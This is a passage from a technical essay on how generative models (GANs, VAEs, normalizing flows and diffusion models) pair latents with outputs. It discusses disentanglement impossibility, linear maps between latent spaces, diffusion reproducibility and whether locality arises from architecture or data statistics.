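A well-known theorem by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, rests on the same ambiguity. A representation is *disentangled* if each of its coordinates captures one factor of variation in the data, such as pose or lighting. The theorem requires a latent with more than one dimension and a density that factorises, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, which means that the coordinates are independent. A standard Gaussian prior meets both conditions. There are then infinitely many invertible maps $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while every coordinate of $f(z)$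 depends on every coordinate of $z$:

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j, \text{ almost everywhere.}$$

The proof constructs these maps. It first transforms each coordinate separately so that the latent becomes a standard Gaussian. It then multiplies the result by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries, and finally undoes the first transformation. If the prior is already a standard Gaussian, only the matrix remains. In two dimensions, one suitable matrix is

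$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & -\sqrt{3}/2 \\ -\sqrt{3}/2 & -1/2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which mixes both old coordinates into each new one.

Suppose a learning method finds a representation with pose in one coordinate and lighting in another. A second generative model with latents $f(z)$ yields the same pictures, and relative to that model the representation is thoroughly entangled. The pictures alone don't determine which model the method should disentangle. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that more data would not help. They don't conclude that disentanglement is hopeless in practice. Inductive biases may lead a method to one solution rather than another, but the biases have to suit the data.

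The map $f$ is a re-pairing, so the theorem also counts against the premise that the prior and the data fix the pairing. But it proves less about how readable concepts are than it may seem to, because with a Gaussian prior the maps in the proof are orthogonal matrices, which don't change the accuracy of a linear probe. A re-pairing has to be nonlinear to make a concept harder to read.

### A re-pairing that hides a concept

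Let the latent $z = (z_1, z_2)$ come from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, and let the generator $G$ draw a tree exactly when $z_1 > 0$. A linear probe through the origin predicts a tree when $w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 > 0$. With weights $w = (1, 0)$, the probe is always right.

The distance $r$ of the latent from the origin exceeds $R$ with probability $e^{-R^2/2}$. Setting this to one half gives the median radius, $R = \sqrt{2 \ln 2} \approx 1.18$. Let $A$ fix every point within this radius and rotate every point farther out by 90 degrees anticlockwise, from $(z_1, z_2)$ to $(-z_2, z_1)$. Each point stays on its own circle around the origin, and the Gaussian density is constant on each circle, so $A$ preserves the prior. The new generator $G'(z) = G(A(z))$ draws trees in half of its pictures, as $G$ does.

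The latents that produce trees have changed, however. Within the median radius, $G'$ still draws a tree when $z_1 > 0$, so the trees lie to the right. Beyond it, $G'$ draws a tree when $z_2 < 0$, so the trees lie at the bottom. If the probe's weights point at an angle $\delta$ from the direction of the trees, the probe is correct for a fraction $1 - \delta/180°$ of the latents.

| Probe's weights | Accuracy within the median radius | Accuracy beyond it | Overall accuracy |
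|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), right | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| (1, −1), right and down | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| (0, −1), down | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| (1, 1), right and up | 75% | 25% | 50% |

For any direction between right and down, the two angles add up to 90 degrees, so the overall accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{90°}{180°} = 75\%.$$

The angles add up to more for all other directions, so 75% is the maximum. The latent still determines whether the picture has a tree, and a nonlinear probe that checked the radius first would be right every time.

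The example also works without the abrupt change at the median radius, which a network that computes a continuous function cannot reproduce exactly. Rotating each point by any angle that depends only on its radius preserves the Gaussian. If the angle is $360° \times (1 - e^{-r^2/2})$, which changes smoothly, the trees lie in every direction equally often, and no linear probe through the origin does better than 50%. In a latent with hundreds of coordinates, the same rotation can act on any two of them and leave the rest unchanged.

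A re-pairing can therefore reduce the accuracy of a probe on the latent itself, which is the starting point of a depth profile, from perfect to chance. The rest of the profile need not change, because one could build $G'$ by putting a few layers that compute $A$ in front of an unchanged $G$.

### What selects the pairing in each family

The four families of generative models differ in how far training settles the pairing.

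A GAN's discriminator receives only pictures, not the latents that produced them, so $G$ and $G \circ A$ do equally well against every discriminator. Which one training produces depends on the starting weights, the course of training and the functions that the network learns easily. A strong swirl would make the picture change rapidly with the latent, and a network may be slow to learn such a function. That would make gentle pairings more likely, but would still leave many possible. If the first layer multiplies $z$ by a matrix of independent Gaussian starting weights of equal variance, then plain gradient descent is as likely to end at $G(Rz)$ as at $G(z)$ for any rotation $R$, because neither the starting weights nor the prior favours a direction. Repeated training runs should therefore yield different pairings, even with the same data and architecture.

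A VAE's encoder maps each image to a cloud of latents, and the encoder and decoder have to agree on which latents go with which images. This agreement alone would not select a pairing. If the encoder could produce clouds of any shape, both networks could switch to a different pairing without changing the objective's value. But standard encoders describe each cloud by a mean and a separate variance for every coordinate, so the cloud's axes must line up with the coordinates. In general, a new pairing would tilt or bend the clouds into shapes that the encoder cannot represent. The encoder can still represent the clouds if the coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped, so the objective leaves at least those choices to chance.

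Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, tested how much this restriction matters. They added a normalizing flow to the encoder of a β-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable weight on the prior term, so that the encoder could produce more flexible clouds. They kept the rest of the architecture and training the same. They measured disentanglement with a score from 0 to 1 that rises when each latent coordinate helps predict only one known factor. With the flow added, the average score over 10 runs fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites, a dataset of simple flat shapes, and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, which shows coloured objects in a room. In these experiments, the form of the encoder influenced which latents the decoder paired with which pictures, although the encoder isn't needed to generate pictures.

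Chance also had a large effect in Locatello and colleagues' experiments. They trained more than 12,000 VAEs on seven datasets, with six variants of the objective, six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds. The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Objective and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. All the models had the same convolutional architecture, so the experiment doesn't measure the architecture's influence. The scores also penalise rotations of the latent space that would not affect a linear probe, so how well a probe could read the concepts may have varied less than the scores did.

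A normalizing flow's training objective does not select the pairing either, because $G$ and $G \circ A$ assign the same probability to every picture. Simon and colleagues demonstrated the consequence by training 720 flows on artificial data with three, six or nine known factors. Half the flows had an added penalty that pushed the effects of different latent coordinates on the output to be perpendicular. All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it often recovered them almost perfectly.

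They also proved that, under further technical conditions, perpendicular effects determine the factors up to their order and a separate invertible, possibly nonlinear, transformation of each one. The proof requires either independent factors, of which at most one is Gaussian, or factors that can occur in every combination. *Mechanistic Independence*, by Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), derives related results from how the factors act on the output, whatever the distribution of the latents. In the simplest case, the factors affect non-overlapping sets of pixels. These theorems challenge the impossibility result only for data and models that meet such conditions. A Gaussian prior doesn't guarantee these conditions, so they have to come from the data, the training method or the form of the network.

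Xi and Bloem-Reddy proved that the form of a *monotone triangular* flow allows only one pairing of latents with outputs for a given prior and output distribution. Such a flow computes the first output number from the first latent number alone, the second from the first two, and so on, and each output number increases with the last latent number it depends on. For the first coordinate, the pairing is unique because an increasing function that preserves a continuous distribution on a line must leave every point in place. Otherwise the median or some other quantile would move. The same reasoning applies to each later coordinate in turn.

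The pairing depends on the order of the pixels, which is part of the network's design, so this uniqueness doesn't support the premise. Practical flows usually relax that order. *Deep Generative Models as the Probability Transformation Functions* (Bondar, Trembovetskvi and colleagues, 2025) describes coupling layers, in which one part of the vector passes through unchanged and determines how the layer scales and shifts the other part. Stacking many such layers with different splits removes the strict order, so a single pairing is no longer guaranteed.

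**Diffusion models.** Deterministic sampling solves a differential equation, and the data and the noising process define that equation without reference to a network. If $\sigma$ is the amount of noise and $p_\sigma$ the distribution of pictures with that much noise added, the equation is

$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma} = -\sigma \, \nabla_x \log p_\sigma(x),$$

which the sampler solves from a large $\sigma$ down to zero. The gradient $\nabla_x \log p_\sigma(x)$ points towards more probable noisy pictures. Re-pairings of the exact solution have the same output distribution but do not solve this equation, so the method excludes them. In this form, a noise schedule that only changes how quickly $\sigma$ falls makes no difference to the exact pairing, though it can change the error of a sampler that takes a limited number of steps.

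Two pixels are enough to compare these rules. Suppose their brightnesses each follow a standard Gaussian and have a correlation of 0.6. A triangular flow that starts with pixel 1 must compute $x_1 = z_1$ and $x_2 = 0.6 z_1 + 0.8 z_2$. One that starts with pixel 2 must compute $x_2 = z_2$ and $x_1 = 0.8 z_1 + 0.6 z_2$. In diffusion, if the data have variance $\lambda$ along some direction, the noisy data have variance $\lambda + \sigma^2$ along it. The equation becomes $dx/d\sigma = \sigma x / (\lambda + \sigma^2)$, so $x$ shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\lambda + \sigma^2}$. If $x$ starts at $\sigma z$ with a very large $\sigma$, it ends at $\sqrt{\lambda}\, z$. For these two pixels, $\lambda$ is 1.6 along the direction in which both brighten together and 0.4 along the perpendicular direction.

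| Generator | Pixels for $z = (1, 0)$ |
|---|---|
| Triangular flow, pixel 1 first | (1.00, 0.60) |
| Triangular flow, pixel 2 first | (0.80, 0.00) |
| Exact diffusion | (0.95, 0.32) |

All three generators have the same prior and output distribution, but they map the same latent to different outputs. Because the data are Gaussian, their pairings of latents with outputs differ only by rotations or reflections, so a linear probe would recover a concept equally well from each. With other data, the pairings can differ nonlinearly.

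The premise is therefore false in general but nearly true for diffusion, where the method supplies the missing rule for which latent produces which output. A real network only approximates the gradient, and its errors can depend on its architecture, so it is informative to compare different diffusion models on the same starting noise. Developers can also change the rule by choosing how to pair noise with data during training.

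### Linear maps between the latents of different models

Asperti and Tonelli (2022), in *Comparing the latent space of generative models*, found that unrelated models organise their latents much more similarly than the freedom in architecture and objective would suggest. They compared four generators of faces: a basic VAE and a basic GAN with 64 latent numbers each, a more advanced "split" VAE (SVAE) with 150, and StyleGAN with 512. The first three learned from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, cropped and reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. StyleGAN learned from a high-resolution version of a subset of CelebA.

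To compare two models, they encoded the same pictures in both and used linear regression to predict one latent from the other. They used either all the pictures or a "support set" of about 150, chosen to be extreme in the latent variables that mattered most for reconstruction. A GAN has no encoder, so they trained a separate network to recover its latents from pictures. They trained five copies of each model except StyleGAN and averaged the results.

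Each row of the table covers one source model. The image error is the mean squared difference between the original picture and its reconstruction, given first for the source model using its own latent, then for each target model using the mapped latent. The latent error, in brackets, is the mean squared error of the regression. When the source and target are the same kind of model, they come from different training runs.

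| Source | Image error without mapping | Mapped to VAE | Mapped to SVAE | Mapped to GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.0073 | 0.0103 (0.03) | 0.0105 (0.72) | 0.0339 (0.49) |
| SVAE | 0.0035 | 0.0125 (0.195) | 0.0067 (0.20) | 0.0388 (0.63) |
| GAN | 0.0284 | 0.0254 (0.50) | 0.0275 (0.86) | 0.0335 (0.43) |

The mapped pictures generally kept the original's pose, colours and overall appearance, though details of the face could change. Asperti and Tonelli compare the image errors with 0.116, the average difference between two random CelebA pictures. A model that always outputs the average face is a stricter baseline. Its error would be half as large, 0.058, because two random pictures both vary around the average. If the errors in the table come from ordinary CelebA pictures, the maps between the VAEs have errors about 80% or more below this baseline, but the error of the map from the SVAE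 to the GAN is only about a third below it.

Mapping into the GAN gave the largest error, even from another run of the same GAN. Much of that error probably comes from recovering the latents, since the GAN reconstructed pictures poorly even without any mapping (0.0284). The table therefore can't show whether the two GAN runs paired latents with outputs differently.

StyleGAN reconstructed its own pictures with an error of 0.026 but those in the support set with an error of 0.251. Asperti and Tonelli suspect that it can't produce many of the support set's faces, so they fitted the maps on pictures that StyleGAN had generated. They also used its intermediate vector $w$ instead of the noise latent $z$, because they did not expect a linear map to approximate the eight layers between the two. The map from $w$ to the SVAE's latent space had a latent error of about 0.45, and the SVAE's pictures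 from true and mapped latents differed by 0.014. In the opposite direction, the StyleGAN pictures differed by 0.076.

They concluded that the organisation of the latent space depends on the data and seems largely independent of the training run, the architecture and the objective. Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) tested this in *All Roads Lead to Rome?* on a wider range of models, all generating 64 × 64 CelebA faces. They used a GAN and a VAE with 512 latent numbers each, a VQVAE (an autoencoder that builds its codes from a learned list of vectors) with 768, and a normalizing flow and a diffusion model with 12,288 each.

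They fitted linear maps on 9,000 pictures and tested them on 100. For most maps from the flow and the diffusion model, they used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, because a regression with more inputs than examples can fit its training data perfectly without generalising. For the GAN, they used pictures it had generated and again took its intermediate style vectors as latents. As a baseline, they used a "random encoder" that assigned each picture an arbitrary Gaussian vector.

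The maps from the VQVAE and the flow gave the best pictures. Those from the VAE and the diffusion model barely outperformed the random encoder. Badrinath and colleagues attribute the VAE's failure to information lost in encoding, since its own reconstructions were also poor. The diffusion model's failure is weak evidence about its pairing, because its "latents" were real pictures with heavy random noise added, rather than the starting noise from which a deterministic sampler would produce those pictures. Maps into the diffusion model often preserved the shapes in a picture but not its colours.

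Badrinath and colleagues also trained linear probes for the 40 attributes labelled in CelebA. Probes for "male" and "heavy makeup" were right about 80% of the time on the latents of the flow, the VAE and the VQVAE. To test whether two models represented an attribute similarly, they trained a probe on one model's latents and checked how often its prediction changed when they replaced a latent with one mapped from the other model. For nearly all pairs of models, predictions agreed most often on attributes related to gender. They suggest that agreement is high for attributes that about half the pictures have, such as smiling, or that explain much of the difference between pictures. In the flow, probe accuracy levelled off by epoch 6 of 26, so the structure that the probes detect formed early in training.

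### What a good linear map shows

If an invertible matrix $M$ turns one model's latents into another's, a linear probe with weights $w$ on $Mz$ gives the same output as one with weights $M^\top w$ on $z$, so linear probes can read any concept equally well from both latents. A near-perfect linear map therefore rules out drastic differences like the swirl. Two runs of the basic VAE come close to having such a map, with a latent error of 0.03.

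The larger errors allow much more. In the tree example, the re-pairing reduces the best probe's accuracy from 100% to 75%, yet the best linear map from $z$ to $A(z)$ has a mean squared error of 0.26 per coordinate. Most latent errors between different kinds of model are larger than 0.26, so a re-pairing like this could have taken place. The errors don't prove that it has, since poor encoders and lost detail also raise them.

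Small image errors don't remove this doubt. In the SVAE, 20 of the 150 latent variables accounted for about 75% of the gain in reconstruction, and the most important ones mainly changed the brightness of all or part of the picture. A map can reproduce these variables accurately but get many of the others wrong, which would explain how the VAE-to-SVAE map had a latent error of 0.72 but an image error of only 0.0105. A concept that affects few pixels, such as an earring, could differ completely between the models and hardly change the image error.

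Using faces also makes agreement between models more likely. The pictures show one kind of object in roughly the same position, and a few properties, such as background, pose and hair colour, account for much of the variation. Any model that compresses such pictures benefits from representing those properties, and a linear map can then translate between the models' latents. Neither study tested models trained on varied scenes, and Badrinath and colleagues leave datasets with several classes of image to later work. Neither study varied the architecture by itself either, because different kinds of model also differed in their objective and usually in the size of their latents. The results therefore show that some structure persists when all of these change together, but not how much each one matters.

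The maps connect only the latents, or the style vectors that take their place, so they don't show whether hidden layers match. Two generators with perfectly matched latents and identical pictures could still differ in the depth at which "smiling" is easiest to read. A match at one depth is weak evidence of a match at another. For example, StyleGAN's style vectors mapped fairly well to the latents of a VAE, but Asperti and Tonelli did not expect those vectors to be linearly related to the noise latents from which StyleGAN computes them.

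## Whether the architecture influences the pairing

Researchers can test the second premise directly by starting two diffusion models from the same noise. If the data and the latent space determine the pairing, a U-Net and a transformer trained on the same pictures should turn that noise into the same picture.

### The same noise in different networks

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, ran this comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of varied 32 × 32 pixel photographs. Some networks were U-Nets and others were transformers (DiT and U-ViT). The models also differed in their training objectives, how training added noise, and the solver, but all used deterministic sampling.

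To compare two pictures, they used a separate network that detects copied images. It turns each picture into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures the similarity of the pictures. The *reproducibility score* of two models is the probability that their pictures from the same noise have a similarity above 0.6:

$$\text{RP} = \Pr[\text{sim}(x_1, x_2) > 0.6].$$

Zhang and colleagues estimated this probability from 10,000 noise samples. The threshold is strict, since pictures with a similarity above 0.4 already look very much alike. A second score, which doesn't use the copy detector, is the share of pairs whose pixels differ by less than 15 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255.

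In the main comparison of seven models, no two models scored below 0.70 on the first measure or 0.68 on the second. If the pairing could vary freely between training runs, agreement this high would be practically impossible. Architecture could still have an effect, because for the least similar models about 30% of the pairs missed the threshold. Only one of the seven models, a U-ViT, was a transformer, and the models also differed in objective and solver, so the scores don't show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the architecture.

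Zhang and colleagues also mapped a region of the noise space. They chose three noise samples that gave three different kinds of picture, then generated pictures from a 100 × 100 grid of points on the plane through them. They marked which of the three original pictures each new one resembled most. The maps looked much the same for three models, and neighbouring points usually gave similar pictures. But all three models were built on U-Nets, so the maps provide little evidence about transformers.

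Models that take a class label also produced matching pictures, provided they received the same noise and label. A picture from a model without labels matched that of a model with labels only when it happened to belong to the requested class. The label is therefore part of the input that determines the picture, as a text prompt is.

### The ideal denoiser

The explanation for this agreement starts from what a diffusion network learns to do. During training it receives a picture with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to it and estimates the clean picture, so it works as a *denoiser*. The objective penalises the squared error of the estimate. The best possible estimate is then the average of all the clean pictures $x_0$ that could lie behind the noisy picture $x$, each weighted by its probability:

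$$D^*(x, \sigma) = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x].$$

This *ideal denoiser* also supplies the gradient in the sampling equation, because $\nabla_x \log p_\sigma(x) = (D^*(x, \sigma) - x)/\sigma^2$. Substituting that expression gives

$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma} = \frac{x - D^*(x, \sigma)}{\sigma}.$$

As $\sigma$ falls, each step moves the noisy picture towards the denoiser's current estimate. The right-hand side depends on the distribution of pictures and the noise level, but not on any network. Two networks that learned $D^*$ exactly would therefore have the same pairing, even if their layers were very different.

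For a finite training set $y_1, \dots, y_N$, Bayes' rule gives the ideal denoiser explicitly:

$$D^*(x, \sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(x, \sigma)\, y_i, \qquad w_i(x, \sigma) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|x - y_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\!\big(-\|x - y_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the probability that $x$ is a noisy version of training picture $y_i$. At high noise, the weights are nearly equal and the estimate is close to the average of the training set. As the noise decreases, the nearest training picture comes to have almost all the weight. Once a single picture $y_k$ has all of it, the equation becomes $dx/d\sigma = (x - y_k)/\sigma$. Its solution is $x - y_k = c\,\sigma$, where $c$ is a constant vector, so the difference shrinks to zero with the noise and the output is an exact copy of $y_k$.

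Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain that as $x$ gets closer to a training picture, that picture receives more weight and pulls $x$ more strongly towards itself, so one picture comes to dominate. More generally, they explain that the exact equation copies training pictures because it reverses the process that added the noise and so must end at the distribution where that process began, which is the training set.

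Suppose each picture has two pixels and the training set contains only a white picture, $(1, 1)$, and a black one, $(-1, -1)$. The formula then gives the same estimate for both pixels, $\tanh\big((x_1 + x_2)/\sigma^2\big)$. The sampler produces the white picture if the two numbers in the starting noise have a positive sum, and the black one if the sum is negative. The data completely determine this pairing of noise with pictures, but the generator can never make a grey picture or one with a white and a black pixel.

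A useful diffusion model therefore has to differ from the ideal denoiser of its training set. The architecture may determine how it differs, so it could still influence the pairing.

### Copying and generalising

Zhang and colleagues observed both kinds of behaviour when they trained U-Nets of different sizes on subsets of CIFAR-10. Large networks trained on few pictures produced what the formula for $D^*$ predicts. Different models agreed closely, and their outputs were copies of training pictures. Zhang and colleagues call this the memorisation regime.

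With more data, the models stopped copying their training pictures. Zhang and colleagues tracked this by measuring how often a generated picture had a similarity of no more than 0.6 to every training picture. The models agreed less with one another at intermediate training set sizes, but they agreed again once the set was large enough for them to make new pictures reliably. Zhang and colleagues argue that in this generalisation regime, the networks learn the denoiser of the wider distribution from which the training pictures came.

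They support this with two experiments. In one, they trained a network on samples from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, for which they could calculate the correct gradient. The network's error fell as the number of samples grew. In the other, they treated the outputs of a trained diffusion model as the "true" distribution and trained a second model on them. Given the same noise, the two models reached a reproducibility score of 0.80.

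In the second experiment, the second model trained only on the first model's pictures, without the noise vectors that had produced them, yet it largely recovered which vector went with which picture. Diffusion training can therefore reconstruct a pairing from the output distribution alone, whereas a GAN's objective does not reward doing so.

Learning the wider distribution cannot be the whole explanation, though. A finite set of photographs is compatible with many distributions, and the one with the lowest training error contains only the training photographs. Something else must lead different networks to generalize beyond those photographs in similar ways.

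### Agreement from Gaussian statistics

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trace much of the agreement to simple statistics of the data. They took two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 pictures from FFHQ, a dataset of face photographs, and reduced them to 32 × 32 pixels. They trained a U-Net and a DiT on each set and gave the four models the same 512 noise samples. From the same noise sample, the models generated similar pictures regardless of training set or architecture. These pictures were closer to each other than to their nearest neighbours in the training data, which rules out copying as the cause.

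The researchers then calculated what a purely linear denoiser would produce. Such a denoiser can use only the mean picture $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. It treats the data as if they were Gaussian. If sampling starts at noise level $\sigma_T$, its pairing is

$$x_0 = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2} (\Sigma + \sigma_T^2 I)^{-1/2} (x_T - \mu).$$

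As in the earlier example with two correlated pixels, this rescales the noise along each principal direction of the data, by a factor of $\sqrt{\lambda/(\lambda + \sigma_T^2)}$ for a direction with variance $\lambda$. The Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* explains that the amount of a feature in the final picture depends on how the initial noise aligns with that feature's direction.

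The linear pictures from the two halves were nearly identical, and they resembled the pictures from the U-Nets and DiTs. To test whether the shared statistics cause the agreement, Wang and colleagues sorted the training pictures along a principal direction and split them so that the two parts had different means or variances. Models trained on these mismatched parts agreed much less. This is good evidence that the data influence the pairing, because the researchers changed the data deliberately instead of only observing a correlation.

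The mathematical part of the paper asks how much the linear denoiser depends on which pictures happen to be in the training set. With $n$ pictures, the learned denoiser behaves on average like the ideal linear one at a somewhat higher noise variance $\kappa$, which satisfies

$$\kappa - \sigma^2 = \frac{\kappa}{n} \, \text{Tr}\big[\Sigma(\Sigma + \kappa I)^{-1}\big].$$

The trace adds up $\lambda/(\lambda + \kappa)$ over all principal directions, so it can't exceed the number of dimensions. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. With 30,000 pictures, $\kappa$ is therefore at most $\sigma^2/(1 - 3{,}072/30{,}000)$, or about 11% above $\sigma^2$. This small correction helps to explain why the two halves gave almost the same linear pictures. With 1,000 pictures, there are fewer pictures than dimensions, so this limit on $\kappa$ no longer applies and the correction can become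 large, particularly at low noise.

The remaining disagreement varies by direction. Along a direction with variance $\lambda$, the denoiser's variance between training sets is proportional to $\lambda/(\lambda + \kappa)^2$. For $\kappa = 1$, this factor is 0.25 when $\lambda = 1$ but only about 0.01 when $\lambda$ is 100 or 0.01. Two linear denoisers therefore differ most along directions whose variance matches the current noise. On faces, they differ mostly in the broad outline of the face at high noise and in fine detail at low noise.

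The exact results hold only for linear denoisers, although U-Nets and DiTs showed the same qualitative patterns. Deep networks also learn statistics that the covariance matrix leaves out, and their outputs matched one another less closely than those of the linear models did. Pictures closer to the linear prediction were more consistent between the halves, but the correlation was only 0.244, so distance from the linear prediction accounted for about 6% of the variation in consistency.

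The linear formula is also limited in what it can explain about concepts. It makes each pixel a linear function of the starting noise, so any linear probe on the resulting picture is equivalent to a linear probe on the noise. If a linear probe cannot read a concept from the raw pixels, it cannot read it from the noise either. Gaussian statistics could therefore explain why two models agree on where a picture is bright or dark, but they are a less promising explanation of why both models put a dog in the same place.

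Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of such agreement in GANs and VAEs to the freedom to rotate a Gaussian latent. A diffusion model has no such freedom, because the distribution of pictures determines the ideal denoiser, and the sampling equation then determines which picture each starting noise leads to. Zhang and colleagues had found little agreement between two GANs trained on CIFAR-10 or between two VAEs trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and took this as a sign that such models fail to capture the data distribution. Rotation is the better explanation, because it applies even to GANs that capture the distribution perfectly.

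### Locality as a property of the network

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the departure from the ideal denoiser to two properties of convolutional networks. One is *locality*. A convolution combines nearby pixels, so after a limited number of layers each output pixel depends only on a neighbourhood of the input. The other is *equivariance*. The network applies the same filter at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

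They derived the best denoiser that obeys each restriction. With locality, every pixel $q$ gets its own weights, which depend only on the neighbourhood that a mask $M_q$ selects:

$$D_q(x, \sigma) = \sum_i w_i^q(x, \sigma)\, y_{i,q}, \qquad w_i^q \propto \exp\!\big(-\|M_q(x - y_i)\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\big).$$

The ideal denoiser compares the whole noisy picture with whole training pictures. The local one makes this comparison separately for each pixel, so the top left corner can come from one training picture and the bottom right from another. It produces a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally. Adding equivariance lets a patch come from any position in a training picture. Equivariance without locality would produce only shifted copies of training pictures.

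Running these formulas requires no network training, but Kamb and Ganguli needed trained networks to set the size of the neighbourhood at each noise level. They compared the predicted pictures with those that convolutional networks without attention layers produced from the same noise. For the best-predicted architecture on each of four datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA), the median $r^2$, the share of the variation in the network's picture that the prediction accounts for, was between 0.94 and 0.96.

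Two further results suggest that the architecture makes a difference. On CelebA faces of 32 × 32 pixels, the model with both locality and equivariance best predicted the pictures generated by a ResNet, a convolutional network that keeps its grid at one size, with a median $r^2$ of 0.96. For a U-Net, the model with locality alone predicted best, with a median of 0.90. On CIFAR-10, the median fell to about 0.77 for U-Nets with self-attention, which lets distant parts of the picture influence each other directly. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention shapes the mosaic into coherent objects. If so, the architecture matters most for the concepts that depth profiles are supposed to track.

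In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues likewise built a denoiser from local patches and attributed its success to local inductive biases in diffusion models.

### Locality as a property of the data

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*. They point out that transformers also produce new pictures, although nothing restricts them to nearby pixels, and that most U-Nets can use the whole picture. In their account, the networks rely mostly on nearby pixels because, in most photographs, nearby pixels carry the most information about each other.

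To see which pixels a network uses, they measured its *sensitivity field*, $\partial D_q / \partial x$, which records how much output pixel $q$ changes when each input pixel changes. The best linear denoiser for centred data, known as the Wiener filter, has a sensitivity field that one can calculate from the covariance matrix. It is row $q$ of

$$W_\sigma = \Sigma(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}.$$

Lukoianov and colleagues trained a U-Net and a DiT on CIFAR-10 and compared their fields at the central pixel, averaged over 32 samples. The two networks' fields looked similar to each other and to the Wiener filter's, and all three shrank as the noise level fell. On CelebA-HQ, where every face is centred and has the same scale, a U-Net's fields instead varied from pixel to pixel, and a pixel near one eye was also sensitive to the area around the other.

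They then changed the data while keeping the architecture. To every CIFAR-10 picture they added a W shape in a random colour, sometimes barely visible. This left the average picture unchanged but made the pixels inside the W vary together. A new U-Net trained on the altered pictures developed a W-shaped sensitivity field once the noise was weak enough for the added colour to be useful. A convolutional network can therefore learn a strongly nonlocal pattern when the data make it useful. The architecture still limits what the network can learn, because a network with too few layers or filters too small to connect the parts of the W could not learn this pattern.

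Their own model combines the two approaches. It uses the local formula but takes the mask for each pixel from the corresponding row of the Wiener filter, keeping the entries above a small threshold. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) shows that this denoiser is a special case of a more general formula for averaging training pictures.

The example with one white and one black training picture shows what is at stake. The two pixels always have the same colour, so every entry of the Wiener filter equals $1/(2 + \sigma^2)$, and a mask based on the data includes both pixels. A network whose layers could see only one pixel at a time would have no such choice. For the starting noise $z = (0.9, -0.4)$, the denoisers lead to these pictures:

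| Denoiser | Output | Kind of picture |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | (1, 1) | Copy |
| Local, with a mask of one pixel | (1, −1) | New, one white and one black pixel |
| Local, with a mask from the data's correlations | (1, 1) | Copy |
| Best linear | (0.35, 0.35) | New, uniform grey |

The data, starting noise and sampling equation are the same in every row. Only the restriction on the denoiser differs, and it changes both which pictures the generator can make and which noise leads to them.

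### Comparing the two accounts

Lukoianov and colleagues tested the competing formulas against a U-Net without attention layers, using the same starting noise. They also trained a second U-Net with the same architecture and data but different starting weights. The table gives the average $r^2$ over 128 samples. A negative value means the prediction was worse than a constant one.

| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
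|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.549 | 0.400 | 0.187 |
| Wiener filter | 0.408 | 0.818 | 0.469 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's model | 0.303 | 0.831 | 0.402 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' model | 0.589 | 0.902 | 0.491 |
| Second U-Net | 0.852 | 0.981 | 0.969 |

Masks based on the data gave the best formula on all three datasets. But Kamb and Ganguli's model scored 0.303 on CIFAR-10 here and about 0.94 in their own tests, so the results depend heavily on the choice of networks and the details of the set-up. Lukoianov and colleagues also revised that model's scores between two versions of their paper, from 0.795 to 0.831 on CelebA-HQ and from 0.283 to 0.402 on MNIST. The table is a fair ranking for one kind of U-Net, but it isn't enough to establish which account is right in general.

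The last row is more informative. On MNIST, two U-Nets that differed only in their starting weights agreed at 0.969, while the best formula reached 0.491. Pixel correlations, at least as this formula uses them, therefore do not explain a large part of the pairing that the networks share. That part could come from more complex patterns in the data, such as the shapes of digits, or from the networks' shared architecture. Including a DiT in the same test would have helped to separate these possibilities. If it had also agreed with the first U-Net at about 0.97, the architecture could hardly explain the shared part.

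In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023) examined the patterns that a trained denoiser preserves when it removes noise. They found waves that adapt to the edges and smooth areas of each picture. Networks also developed such patterns when trained on simple artificial images for which different patterns would have worked better. The data alone would not explain this tendency, so it must come from the network or its training. The Wiener filter simplifies this behavior by using the same sensitivity field for every picture, which Lukoianov and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

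The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because the covariance of the data can determine which pixels are useful, while the architecture determines whether and how easily a network can use them. When a network can learn to use those pixels, its architecture has little effect on the pairing. The remaining question is when a network can't learn to do so.

### Conditions under which architectures diverge

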